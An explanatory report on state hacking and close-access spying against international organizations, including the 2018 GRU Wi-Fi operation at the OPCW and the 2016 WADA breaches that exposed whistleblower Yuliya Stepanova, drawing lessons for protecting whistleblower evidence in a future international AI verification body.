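# State cyber and close-access operations against international organizations, and what they mean for whistleblower evidence in AI verification

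## Why states spy on international organizations

An international organization is a body that states create, usually by treaty, to do work that no government could do credibly alone, such as checking that a country has destroyed its chemical weapons or trying people for war crimes. The United Nations and its agencies are the best known. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which polices drug use in sport, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose tasks include tracing people who go missing in wars, have a different legal status but do similar work and face similar attacks.

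Governments have spied on international organizations since the early decades of the UN. Global Issues' *U.N. a Playground for Spies of all Political Stripes* (2010) recounts evidence before a 1975 congressional committee that the CIA placed a Russian-speaking lip-reader in the Security Council chamber during the Cold War to follow what Soviet delegates whispered. Much of this spying now happens over computer networks. The Hacker News' *APT28-Linked HOOKEDGE Backdoor Targets European Government and Diplomatic Organizations* (2026) describes a recent campaign that the security firm Recorded Future links, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

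### What the files contain

The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias point out in the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* (2021) that international organizations collect information on sanctions, arms control, ceasefires and breaches of the laws of war. Some of this information is valuable to governments because a delegation that knows how the others will vote, and what they would settle for, can tell where to apply pressure.

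Inspection plans matter most to the state being inspected, because advance notice gives it time to clear the site. Laboratory results can settle whether a government used a banned weapon or doped its athletes, which gives that government a reason to learn the results early, or to learn enough about the testing to dispute it.

States may also spy on international organizations to identify people. Courts hold the names of witnesses, inspectorates hold the names of informants, and aid agencies hold records of people who fled a government that might try to find them. Identity data includes names and anything else that can reveal a source, such as contact details, the technical traces of a message, or a fact that only a few people could have known. *Cybersecurity in the United Nations system organizations* (Flores Callejas, Afifi and Lozinskiy, 2021), a review for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit,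 warns that a leak could have serious consequences for many of the people whose data UN bodies hold.

### Four aims

Spies go after this material in order to read it, to discredit the organization, to obstruct its work, or to find people.

The classic aim is to read private communications. On 31 January 2003, while the Security Council argued over Iraq, Frank Koza, an official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to colleagues that the agency was "mounting a surge" against Council members to learn their voting plans and negotiating positions. The Observer, a London newspaper, published the memo and said it had verified it, and CBS News then quoted it.

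To discredit an international organization, a state has to publicize the material it uses. According to *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the US Department of Justice's announcement of a 2018 indictment, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, released medical records of about 250 athletes under the name of a fictitious activist group, after altering some of the documents. The prosecutors say the officers were retaliating against the anti-doping bodies that had exposed Russia's state doping programme.

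A state may spy on an international organization to obstruct its investigations. Former Iraqi officials later described how their intelligence services bugged the hotel rooms of UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s and listened to their telephone calls to learn which site they would inspect next and clean it out before they arrived.

Intent to find people is harder to prove, because an intruder looking for one person leaves the same traces as one who is browsing. In August 2016, WADA (2016) confirmed that someone had illegally obtained the password of Yuliya Stepanova, a runner who had been its key whistleblower on doping in Russian athletics, and had opened her account in its database. That database stores athletes' whereabouts for drug testing, and Stepanova was then in hiding in the United States, according to DW's *Hackers target doping whistleblower Stepanova* (2016). WADA named no culprit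 but said the intruder had opened no other athlete's account, which suggests an interest in her in particular.

One theft can serve several of these aims. A state's analysts can read a stolen file, and the state can later leak it to reporters or pass it to whoever is looking for the person it describes.

### Ways in

Most operations probably begin as remote intrusion, in which the attacker breaks into a network over the internet. This costs little and exposes nobody to arrest. It often starts with spear-phishing, a deceptive message written for a particular person to obtain a password or install malicious software. The American indictment alleges that GRU officers registered web addresses resembling those of WADA and the Court of Arbitration for Sport, then wrote to WADA's employees. UN officials told Flores Callejas and colleagues that attacks on users were the most common and fastest growing.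 An employee who falls for such a message may never know it, and the inspectors warn that the resulting intrusion can go undetected for years. Security specialists call the time between entry and discovery dwell time.

Some attackers exploit software flaws instead of tricking staff by email. Software makers issue fixes, but an organization that installs them late remains exposed to flaws that competent attackers already know about. Old systems are a particular worry in the UN, where some bodies run software that current fixes may no longer cover. Prompt patching does not help against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the maker has issued a fix. It also may not stop an intruder who comes in through another agency. UN bodies often share premises, data centres or servers, so someone who has broken into a weakly defended agency can move on to a stronger one, and the movement may look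 like ordinary traffic.

When remote methods fail, an intelligence service can send people to carry out a close-access operation, which is an intrusion from physically near the target, for example against its Wi-Fi from a parked car or a hotel. The US Department of Justice says that when GRU phishing produced no password, or produced one for an account without the right permissions, a team flew to the target's location, broke in through the Wi-Fi, and passed the access to colleagues in Russia. In September 2016, two officers allegedly did this at a hotel in Lausanne during an anti-doping conference and reached the laptop of a senior Canadian official staying there. Their main target was the official's home network in Canada. Staff are outside their employer's defences when they travel, and conference announcements show in advance where they will be.

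A state can intercept an organization's messages without entering its network, because they leave the building over cables that belong to a telecommunications company, which is subject to the law of the country it operates in. Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*, a 2015 investigation by ProPublica and The New York Times based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, found that AT&T had helped the NSA carry out a secret court order to tap the internet line serving UN headquarters in New York. The documents refer to the company only by a code name. The reporters identified it as AT&T from details such as the date of a cable repair after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, and several former intelligence officials confirmed the match. The UN's own technicians would find such a tap very hard to detect because it sits on equipment they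 do not control. Encryption can hide the content of messages from it, but often not who wrote to whom.

The oldest way to spy on an international organization is through an insider, whom an intelligence service either recruits from the existing staff or plants there. In the mid-1980s American intelligence agencies counted 773 Soviet citizens working in the UN and its agencies, including 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), about a quarter of those in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers, and the KGB could read some of the UN's coded cables. These are a rival's estimates, from a report that also complained that the West was paying for most of the Soviet operation. The United States, in turn, was reported in the press to have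 used UNSCOM, the UN commission charged with disarming Iraq, to spy on Iraqi security and military services. After those reports, a UN panel recommended that the commission use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

### Members, hosts and protectors

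An international organization cannot treat foreign governments as outsiders, as a defence ministry can, because they elect its leadership, approve its budget, propose candidates for its jobs and have a right to many of its papers. They also spy on it. The Nation's *WikiLeaks Reveals State Department Pushed Diplomats to Spy* describes a July 2009 directive, released by WikiLeaks, in which the State Department ordered American diplomats to collect intelligence on UN officials. Four years later Der Spiegel reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had broken into the UN's video conferences and had a particular interest in the IAEA. The UN responded that it would be in touch with the relevant authorities, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA may have spied on UN. Big deal, or business as usual?* An organization in that position has few other options, because it can hardly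 expel one of its most powerful members for spying.

An international organization also has no intelligence service to tell it who is inside its network. States have spent decades building such services, but they are reluctant to let an international agency build one because it could spy on them. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

International organizations also depend on member states for protection. In a speech on 23 January 2003, an American official said that the United States had given UN inspectors counterintelligence support against Iraqi attempts to penetrate their organizations (transcribed in CNN 2003). Koza wrote his memo about the Security Council eight days later. The two activities had different targets, and the help to the inspectors may have been sincere. But an organization that takes security advice from a member state has to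 assume that the state has interests of its own.

The host state, the country where the organization has its seat or office, is responsible for protecting it on the ground. International agreements oblige hosts to keep the organization's premises and files inviolable, and the UN's lawyers say this duty extends to digital records. Yet the host also has the best opportunity to spy, because the organization connects to the outside world through networks on the host's territory. In The Hague, Dutch military intelligence broke up a Russian operation against the chemical weapons inspectorate in 2018, whereas in New York a court in the host state issued the order for the tap on the UN's internet line. Fox Business' *UN plans to contact AT&T about report it allowed US to wiretap* quoted a UN spokeswoman as saying that American officials had given assurances that they were not monitoring the UN's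 communications. The UN had no obvious way to check those assurances.

### A future inspectorate for AI

An international AI verification body would check whether states and companies keep an agreement on AI, such as a rule that developers must test a powerful model for dangerous uses before releasing it widely. No such body exists yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on equipment in or around the chips and still have unsolved technical problems. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Employees are useful sources because violations are hard to carry out alone, and a developer that lied to inspectors would need everyone who knew to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's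 on Gemini credits 1,254. Automation may shrink those numbers, as Baker and colleagues concede, but people would still run the companies and maintain the data centres. Whistleblower evidence (documents, messages and testimony from insiders) would therefore probably reach such a body early on. The employer, and perhaps its government, would have a strong motive to find out who sent it. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

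### What the public record leaves out

Everything known about this kind of spying comes from operations that somebody discovered or leaked. When the UN inspectors Flores Callejas and colleagues surveyed the UN system, organizations reported that incidents had done limited damage. But the organizations did not record incidents systematically or count them in the same way, and they were unwilling to expose their weaknesses even to the inspectors. Skilled attackers also have no reason to reveal themselves. The inspectors concluded that the true number of breaches was probably much higher than the reported number, and that past known damage was a poor guide to the threat.

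The gap in the public record is unlikely to be random. Operations meant to discredit an organization become public by design, and close-access teams can be caught in the act. Long-term remote spying is the least likely to become public, so collecting information is probably the most underrepresented aim in the record.

The record is also skewed by country. American spying on the UN is known largely because American documents leaked, and Russian operations are known largely because Western governments investigated them and published their findings. Other states may have spied too but be missing from the record because they had no leaker on the scale of Snowden and no adversary willing to name them.

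These sources also support different conclusions. Attribution means saying, publicly or in private, who carried out an operation and on what evidence. An indictment offers detailed attribution, including the names of officers and the dates of their flights, but it remains an accusation until a court tests it. A leaked memo such as Koza's is good evidence of what an agency set out to collect, but weak evidence of whether it succeeded. A victim's own announcement may establish that a break-in happened without identifying the culprit, as WADA's did in Stepanova's case. The known cases can show which methods work and what attackers have been willing to do, but too much is missing to estimate how often attacks occur or to reliably rank the states responsible.

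## The Russian team outside the chemical weapons inspectorate, The Hague, 2018

In April 2018 four Russians parked a hire car next door to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's Wi-Fi. The Dutch, British and American governments identify them as GRU officers. Dutch military intelligence stopped them and sent them home the same day, but said nothing in public until 4 October, when it showed reporters the car, the passports and much of what the men had been carrying. The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, told parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018) that publishing such findings was unusual, and that she hoped it would hamper the officers' work abroad. The disclosure also gave outsiders far more detail about this close-access operation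 than they usually get.

### Two investigations that concerned Russia

The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined. The OPCW (2018) reports that possessor states have destroyed over 96 per cent of their declared stockpiles under its verification. In the spring of 2018, it was also dealing with two poisonings in which Russia had a direct interest.

On 4 March someone had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer and double agent, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check the identification independently, and the OPCW confirmed it. The second case was Douma, a Syrian town where Syria's Russian-backed military had allegedly used chemical weapons on 7 April. The OPCW was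 just starting that investigation when the four men arrived.

According to the *Indictment* in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the OPCW sent out statements on its Salisbury investigation on about 11 and 12 April, a day or two before the team switched on its equipment. A break-in on the 13th was therefore too late to give Moscow advance notice of the main finding. The OPCW's files would still have held the details behind it, such as which laboratories had tested the samples and how. They might also have shown what staff planned to tell member states at a meeting on 18 April, which Britain had requested, according to Wilson (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*. Nearly all of the Douma investigation was still to come, so plans for it would have been more useful to Russia and Syria than anything already released about Salisbury.

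All of this is inferred from the timing. Major General Onno Eichelsheim, who headed the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD), said the seized equipment gave no indication of why the GRU had picked the OPCW. British officials were more willing to suggest a motive. In the UK government's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 89th session*, the British delegation told the other members that the timing was "unlikely to be a coincidence", and PoliticsHome's *Revealed Russian spies tried to hack chemical weapons lab investigating Salisbury attack* reported the suggestion that the GRU wanted to discredit the investigation, as it had done elsewhere. The foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked why Russia would attack the investigators if it were not guilty. That is a poor argument, since a government that believed it was falsely accused would also want to see the investigators'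 files. The operation is evidence that Moscow cared about the OPCW's work, but the case about who poisoned the Skripals has to rest on other evidence.

### From the airport to the car park

Alexei Morenets, Yevgeny Serebriakov, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexei Minin landed at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 10 April, and an official from the Russian embassy escorted them through customs. They carried diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers, according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018), which covered Eichelsheim's briefing.

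Press accounts differ on when the team arrived. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* gives 4 April and attributes the date to Eichelsheim, while Oman Observer's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW*, in nearly the same words, gives 10 April. The 35 slides from Eichelsheim's presentation, which the ministry published, confirm 10 April. They include a picture of the group at Schiphol that day, according to *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), a close reading of the slides on the blog Electrospaces. Reuters took the same date from the presentation, in a report that The Moscow Times ran as *Dutch Authorities Say They Disrupted Russian Attempt to Hack Chemical Weapons Watchdog* (2018). The 4 April date is probably an error that some newspapers copied.

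The four checked into a hotel next to the OPCW. On 11 April Sotnikov and Minin hired a grey Citroën C3 and, according to the indictment, assembled the equipment in its boot. Minin's camera, which the Dutch later recovered, held photographs of the surrounding area taken that day. On 12 April all four checked into a second hotel, also next to the OPCW.

Dutch agents were watching all this, according to the BBC's *How the Dutch foiled Russian 'cyber-attack' on OPCW*. How they first learned of the group is not public. The ministry credited help from the Dutch civilian intelligence service and from Britain. The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that an embassy official involved in the operation may have exposed it by constantly phoning Moscow, on calls that could have been intercepted.

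On Friday 13 April the team parked the Citroën at the Marriott with its boot facing the OPCW. The MIVD intervened at about 4.30 pm. The Russians tried to destroy at least one phone. Officers took them to Schiphol and put them on a plane to Moscow without their belongings.

Accounts differ slightly on how far the attack had got. Bijleveld's letter to parliament describes the men as preparing to hack the OPCW. Her ministry's press release, available as ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), adds that the equipment was running when the MIVD arrived, and the BBC quotes Eichelsheim as saying the team was using it to intercept login details. The accounts are consistent if the men had begun to listen for passwords but had not yet used one. Eichelsheim said nobody had breached the OPCW's security.

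Security teams often watch an intruder for a while before stepping in, to find out what he is looking for. By intervening early, the MIVD gave up that chance. The Electrospaces post suggests that the MIVD might have waited if the target had been a Dutch government agency, whose network it may have had the power to monitor, but that it simply had to protect an international organization. Bijleveld gave a similar explanation, saying that the service acted to protect the integrity of the OPCW, for which the Netherlands bore a particular responsibility as host state.

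### What the equipment could capture

Wi-Fi signals carry beyond the walls of a building, and a better antenna can pick them up from further away than an ordinary laptop can. The team's antenna lay under a jacket on the rear shelf of the Citroën, aimed at the OPCW. It was connected to equipment that could intercept Wi-Fi traffic at long range, identify users and collect their login details. The team could operate the equipment from an attached laptop or over a mobile connection, so nobody had to stay in the car.

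Serebriakov also had a smaller kit in his backpack, with antennas, signal boosters and a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a device costing about 100 dollars that both security testers and criminals use. It imitates a legitimate network so that nearby phones and laptops connect to it instead, and its operator can then watch what they send.

The team mainly wanted passwords, because most of the system's defences cannot distinguish an intruder who logs in with an employee's details from the employee. Eichelsheim said the team also meant to infect the OPCW's network using a technique his service had not seen before, but he did not explain it further.

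### Remote hackers and travelling teams

Morenets and Serebriakov belonged to Unit 26165, a GRU hacking unit headquartered in Moscow that security companies have long tracked as APT28 or Fancy Bear. The indictment accuses seven officers and sets out their roles unusually clearly. Ivan Yermakov researched organizations and their employees online and sent them spear-phishing emails. Artem Malyshev monitored malicious software inside victims' networks. Dmitriy Badin supervised. Morenets travelled with Serebriakov, who was deputy head of a directorate. Yermakov supported them remotely during their 2016 trips to Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne, where they targeted anti-doping officials.

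The indictment calls Sotnikov and Minin military intelligence officers but does not identify them as members of the unit. The Dutch described them as support for the two hackers. They hired the car, and Minin took the photographs.

The unit sent people only when phishing from Russia had not given it enough access. Once the travelling team had got into a network, colleagues at home took over, searched it and copied what they wanted. This may be why the seized equipment held no clue to the purpose of the operation. As the Electrospaces post points out, the men sent to gain access did not need to know which files their colleagues were after.

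The OPCW operation may not have followed this sequence. PoliticsHome reported that the GRU sent the team after failing to hack the OPCW from Moscow, and the OPCW itself had noticed more hostile activity since early 2018. But the indictment's account of The Hague mentions no earlier remote attempt. The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* also attributes remote attacks on the OPCW in April and May to Sandworm, a GRU hacking group that it lists separately from APT28. The car operation and the remote attacks may have been steps in one plan. They may equally have been the work of two parts of the GRU with the same target, with or without much coordination.

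The campaign continued after the team was caught. In May, a month after the four men flew home, GRU hackers impersonated the Swiss federal authorities in emails to OPCW employees.

### Luggage, laptop and the road to Spiez

The men had 20,000 euros and 20,000 dollars in cash. They had taken their rubbish from the hotel room, but Morenets had kept the receipt for his taxi to the airport in Moscow. The driver had picked him up on 10 April in Nesvizhsky Pereulok, a street at the rear entrance of Unit 26165's headquarters. Somebody had also activated one of their phones near a GRU building in Moscow.

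Serebriakov's laptop was more revealing. He had used it to research the OPCW building and its surroundings, and it still held a list of the Wi-Fi networks it had joined. These included hotel networks in Lausanne from September 2016, on the dates when someone broke into a Canadian anti-doping official's laptop there, and one in Kuala Lumpur from December 2017. The British government said that Serebriakov had gone to Malaysia to collect information on the investigation into flight MH17, the airliner that a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people on board, and that the operation had targeted the Malaysian police and the attorney general's office. The network list shows only that the laptop was in a hotel on a certain date. To link it to an attack, investigators need other evidence that an attack took place there at that time. American prosecutors described the match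 for Lausanne in some detail, but for Malaysia the public has to rely mostly on statements by the Dutch and British governments.

The team had train tickets from The Hague to Bern for 17 April and printed maps showing Russian diplomatic buildings in Switzerland. On 9 April, the day before he flew to the Netherlands, Serebriakov had searched online for the Spiez laboratory, which the OPCW accredits to analyse chemical warfare agents and which had tested the Salisbury poison. The British and American governments concluded that the four men meant to do at Spiez what they had tried to do in The Hague. The men never got there, so the plan is inferred from the search, the tickets and the maps, but the choice of target makes sense. A laboratory holds the raw results, and an intruder could read or alter them there without getting past the OPCW's own defences, which may be stronger.

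The Electrospaces post argues that these trained officers were careless because the GRU did not think such trips very dangerous, least of all in the Netherlands, and that defenders should take the carelessness as a warning. In a hostile country, a team would have left at home anything that tied it to its employer. The officers' passports support this explanation, since men who expect diplomatic immunity have less to fear from being caught with an incriminating receipt.

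### Russia's account

Four days after the Dutch press conference, the Russian Foreign Ministry told the state news agency TASS that the men were technical experts on a routine trip to test the computer security of Russian diplomatic missions, which had faced more frequent hacking attempts. It said diplomatic passports and an embassy escort were normal practice. In TASS's *Nothing secret about Russian specialists’ Hague trip, Lavrov assures*, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov added that the four had not hidden from anyone, that the Dutch had kept them from contacting their embassy, and that the affair had looked like a misunderstanding. Neither government had made a formal protest in April. Lavrov said that when the Russian ambassador asked in October to see the case files, Dutch officials told him to wait for the press conference.

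Some of the evidence fits this story. Security testers carry Wi-Fi Pineapples, and people travelling to inspect Russian missions in Switzerland would want maps of them. But a test of the embassy's network does not explain why the men would point an antenna at the OPCW from a hotel car park, or look up a Swiss chemical laboratory the day before leaving Moscow. No court has examined the exhibits, and all of them come from governments in open dispute with Russia. Even so, Russia confirmed the trip and that the equipment belonged to its men. Only the purpose is still disputed, and Russia's explanation of it is hard to believe.

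### Breaking in from across the street

The GRU has since found a way to attack a Wi-Fi network from nearby without sending anyone. The security firm Volexity discovered it in early 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, while investigating a break-in at an unnamed organization that worked on Ukraine. *The Nearest Neighbor Attack* (Koessel, Adair and Lancaster, 2024) made the case public almost three years later.

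The hackers had obtained working passwords by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* explains that these were useless at first because the service that staff used over the internet also required a second proof of identity. The office Wi-Fi had weaker protection, but the hackers needed a device within range to use it. So they broke into an organization across the street, found a computer there that had both a cable connection and a Wi-Fi adapter, and connected it to the target's Wi-Fi. They had also broken into a third organization nearby, from which they could reach the other two.

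The hackers were hard to remove. According to the Volexity report, as quoted by TechTarget, they regained access with an account whose password nobody had reset and through a single system that connected the Wi-Fi to the wired network. Identifying them took longer still, because they relied heavily on tools already on the victim's computers and so left few distinctive traces. Volexity linked the attack to APT28 only after Microsoft published a report on the group in April 2024 that described overlapping evidence. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking operations, also attributes the attack to APT28 and adds that the hackers exploited a zero-day vulnerability.

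Volexity compares the method, in which the nearby device is a neighbour's own computer, to a close-access operation without the risk of arrest. Almost all the Dutch evidence in 2018 came from four men being there in person: the airport photograph, the hire car, the receipt and the laptop. When the attackers use a neighbour's computer instead, the host state's surveillance teams have nobody to follow. The neighbour may be a hotel or a small office that does not know an intelligence service is interested in it. Detection is then left to the targeted organization and its neighbour.

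One published case does not show that the GRU has stopped sending teams, and there is no public evidence that it has used this method against an international organization. Officials at a conference abroad may still be easier to reach from the hotel lobby. The unit is certainly still active, since the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its partners described a campaign of more than two years against companies that deliver aid to Ukraine. Volexity advises possible targets to protect office Wi-Fi as carefully as the services they expose to the internet, because many have added a second login check to those services but still protect their Wi-Fi with only a password.

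## The hacking of the World Anti-Doping Agency and the exposure of a whistleblower's data

Morenets and Serebriakov, two of the men the Dutch caught in The Hague, had spent part of 2016 targeting anti-doping officials, mainly at WADA in Montreal, which had just documented a state doping programme in Russia. In the summer of 2016, someone broke into the WADA account of Yuliya Stepanova, the runner whose evidence had prompted the investigation. American prosecutors later charged GRU officers over the wider campaign but did not mention her account in the indictment.

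### How WADA became a target

Stepanova's husband, Vitaly Stepanov, worked in the education department of RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency. In 2010 he told several WADA officers that coaches were doping his wife and many other elite athletes, and that RUSADA helped hide positive tests. WADA did nothing for three years. Its spokesman, James Fitzgerald, explains in Play the Game's *Ten years of trouble for a whistleblower couple on the run* (2024) that it had no authority to investigate. Under its rules, it would also have had to pass the information to RUSADA or the international athletics federation (IAAF), both of which were accused of protecting cheats.

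In 2013 Stepanova, an 800-metre runner, received a two-year ban for doping. In *Testimony*, given to a US government commission, Stepanova (2018) recalled an infusion that made her heart race until she feared it would stop. She said that her husband helped her to see things differently as the ban approached. WADA's chief investigator referred the couple to a German journalist, Hajo Seppelt. Stepanova had secretly recorded athletes, coaches, doctors and officials talking about doping, and the German broadcaster ARD showed the recordings in December 2014, days after the family left Russia.

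A revised World Anti-Doping Code gave WADA investigative powers from January 2015. A commission led by WADA's first president, Richard Pound, confirmed widespread cheating in Russian athletics that November, and the IAAF suspended the Russian federation. A second inquiry, led by Richard McLaren, reported on 18 July 2016 that the Russian state had subverted drug testing before, during and after the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA then recommended that the Olympic and Paralympic committees refuse every Russian entry for that summer's Games in Rio de Janeiro. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) left the decision to each sport's federation, and 111 Russian athletes missed the Olympics. The Paralympic committee banned the whole Russian team.

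According to the indictment in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, computers began scanning WADA's network for weaknesses on the day McLaren's report came out, and a week later the hackers flooded its website with traffic. Although the timing looks like retaliation for the report, the GRU must have planned at least Morenets's trip to Rio earlier, because he flew there on 10 July, eight days before the report. The GRU already had reason to resent Pound's findings, and the Games were about to bring many of the world's anti-doping officials to Rio.

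### Emails to Montreal, Wi-Fi in Rio

The hackers wanted to get into ADAMS, the database WADA uses to coordinate drug testing. It holds test results and the whereabouts of nearly 30,000 athletes. It also records therapeutic use exemptions, which allow an athlete to take a banned substance for a medical condition.

On 2 August Yermakov, who did the unit's online research, looked up how ADAMS users recover a lost password. Two days later the hackers emailed eleven WADA employees, posing as the agency's chief technology officer, and asked them to confirm their accounts through a link. About four clicked, and the hackers took their passwords. On 5 August Yermakov studied another employee's LinkedIn profile. Within minutes his colleagues prepared a link for that person, who also clicked. On 9 August at least one more employee fell for a false notice about a software update.

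Morenets returned to Rio on 13 August, this time with Serebriakov. Yermakov supported them remotely by researching a hotel chain where Olympic and anti-doping officials were staying, and then the Wi-Fi routers that some of its hotels used. On 19 August, about 15 hours before the two men left, an IOC anti-doping official logged in to ADAMS from a Brazilian internet address with an administrator's password. The hackers captured the password and used it, along with the official's second login, for the Games, to copy large amounts of data on 29 August and 6 September.

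WADA initially suspected that the password had been stolen through spear-phishing, according to its *Cyber Security Update* (2016), published three weeks after it discovered the intrusion. The prosecutors' account came two years later and is probably better, since it draws on more evidence, including a picture on Serebriakov's equipment that placed him at the Games on 14 August. Still, the indictment establishes only who was in the city and when the official logged in, and does not describe the interception itself.

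The damage was limited because the stolen logins opened only a special section of ADAMS, which WADA had created in June for athletes at the Rio Games. The hackers did not get into the rest of the database. But the arrangement also made WADA dependent on the IOC's security, because the IOC administered the section and decided who received a login.

The US Department of Justice suggests that the GRU sent its team to Rio because phishing had failed to produce the right passwords. That could explain the August trip, but Morenets first visited before any of the phishing emails to WADA that prosecutors describe. The unit seems to have prepared phishing and close-access operations at the same time, at least for an event as predictable as the Olympics.

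It also targeted the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), which had campaigned for a full ban on Russia. Over five days in August the hackers made 24,227 attempts to force their way into a database behind one of its websites. A senior USADA official then travelled to Rio and worked over the hotel's Wi-Fi and other networks in the city. On 6 September the hackers obtained the official's passwords and used them to open a mailbox of more than 90,000 messages, some of which summarised athletes' test results and medications. They tried the same passwords on 33 other USADA systems without success. Morenets and Serebriakov had left Rio more than two weeks earlier. Prosecutors say the team had sought lasting access to the Wi-Fi networks that officials used, which may be how the operation continued without them.

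### A strange message in Lausanne

The Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport (CCES), Canada's anti-doping agency, alerted Canadian athletes to the thefts from WADA on 15 September and publicly condemned the hackers on 19 September (CCES, 2016). That same day, according to the prosecutors, Morenets and Serebriakov broke into the Wi-Fi of the Lausanne hotel where a senior CCES official was attending a WADA conference. Serebriakov had taken a room there, and Morenets was in a second hotel nearby where anti-doping officials were also staying.

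The next day the official happened to look in the laptop's "Sent items" folder and found an email the official had never written, addressed to the chief medical officer of another sports organization. It contained what looked like a malicious link and a botched imitation of the official's phone signature, "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen." The hackers had evidently begun using the official's identity to reach another victim.

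The hackers had also begun to move from the laptop into the CCES network in Canada, where they stayed until at least 24 October, when the organization took the network offline. They kept their access for more than a month after one of their emails had revealed the intrusion. The indictment does not say whom the official told or what the CCES did in the meantime, so the delay could reflect a missed warning or a slow investigation.

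That December, the unit began copying more than 100 documents from the computer of FIFA's head of anti-doping, including evidence behind McLaren's reports. In January 2017 it got into the computers of at least four IAAF officials, three weeks before the federation was due to publish a recommendation on readmitting Russia. The timing suggests that the hackers wanted more than embarrassing medical records, since advance knowledge of the recommendation would have been useful to Russian sports officials even if no one leaked it.

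### Stepanova's account

WADA detected the intrusion into Stepanova's account through its regular monitoring, locked the account and told her. It announced the break-in on 13 August 2016. A few days earlier, it had warned people about fake WADA emails asking for ADAMS passwords and said that no athlete's data had been compromised, according to the International Paralympic Committee's notice *WADA warns stakeholders of phishing scams*.

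Stepanova was hiding from people she thought might harm her, but she also hoped to race again, so she had to be available for unannounced testing. Although her name had been public since the ARD documentary, her address was secret, and she had to enter it in a system built to tell officials where athletes are.

On 15 August, Stepanova and her husband spoke to reporters by video link. "If something happens to us, you should know it's not an accident," she said, according to AP's *Stepanova* (2016), which also reported that somebody had hacked the couple's email. They had already moved house. She said she was almost glad that the IOC had refused to let her run in Rio, because anyone who wanted to hurt the family could easily have done so there. WADA and the IAAF had supported lifting her ban to let her compete, but the IOC ruled her out because of her own doping. The Sports Integrity Initiative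 reported that Seppelt was under police protection in Rio.

Play the Game's *Whistleblowers* quotes Stepanova as arguing that the only reason to break into an ADAMS account was to learn where its owner was. Some news reports repeated this as fact, including RFE/RL's *Russian Doping Whistle-Blower Says She Fears For Her Life*, which referred to "the attempt to find her location by unknown hackers".

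The evidence does not establish that the intruder was after Stepanova's location. WADA found that someone had opened her account and no other athlete's, but it did not say which pages the intruder viewed. ADAMS also held medical records, and the hackers who got into its Rio section a few weeks later stole and published some of them. The intruder might have opened Stepanova's file to look for similar material to discredit her.

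Even so, her explanation is the most likely one. She was in hiding, the account held her contact details, and the intruder had apparently broken into her email too. Her records were not released with the others, which suggests that the aim was not to embarrass her. But they may have been left out because she had not competed in Rio, since WADA found that every release up to early October concerned athletes who had.

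It is not certain who broke into Stepanova's account. On 13 September, when WADA blamed a Russian group for the theft of medical records, it said the attack came "on the heels of" the break-in to her account, according to Host City's *WADA confirms attack by Russian cyber espionage group*. Prosecutors later traced the fake web addresses that WADA had warned about to the GRU. Both facts suggest that the same hackers were responsible, but neither shows that her password went to one of those addresses. Whoever broke in could also have used her email, because someone who controls an inbox can often reset other passwords. Yermakov had been reading about password recovery in ADAMS less than two weeks before WADA's announcement.

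### "Fancy Bears"

On 12 September a new website began publishing athletes' medical records. Its owners called themselves the Fancy Bears' Hack Team, a play on the GRU unit's nickname, and posed as activists exposing doping in the West. The first records concerned Americans. A second batch two days later covered 25 athletes from eight countries, including ten from the United States and five from Germany, according to WADA (2016). The leaks eventually covered nearly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries.

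The site sorted athletes by nationality and sport and attached diagnoses to their names, such as attention deficit disorder or "drug addiction". One record gave an athlete's date of birth, the daily dose of a medicine and the name of the doctor who had approved it. An exemption gives an athlete permission to use a substance, so these records were not evidence of cheating. The IOC told DW that none of the athletes named had broken anti-doping rules at the Games. The site nevertheless announced that it had "proof of American athletes taking doping".

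In its October update, WADA said that not all the published data matched what was in ADAMS and that it was still checking the extent of the differences. The indictment says that many of the WADA documents on the site differed from the originals, but it does not list the alterations. To show that a published record was false, athletes might have had to reveal the true one. Altered files also cast doubt on genuine ones, which matters to any organization that may later have to rely on its own records as evidence.

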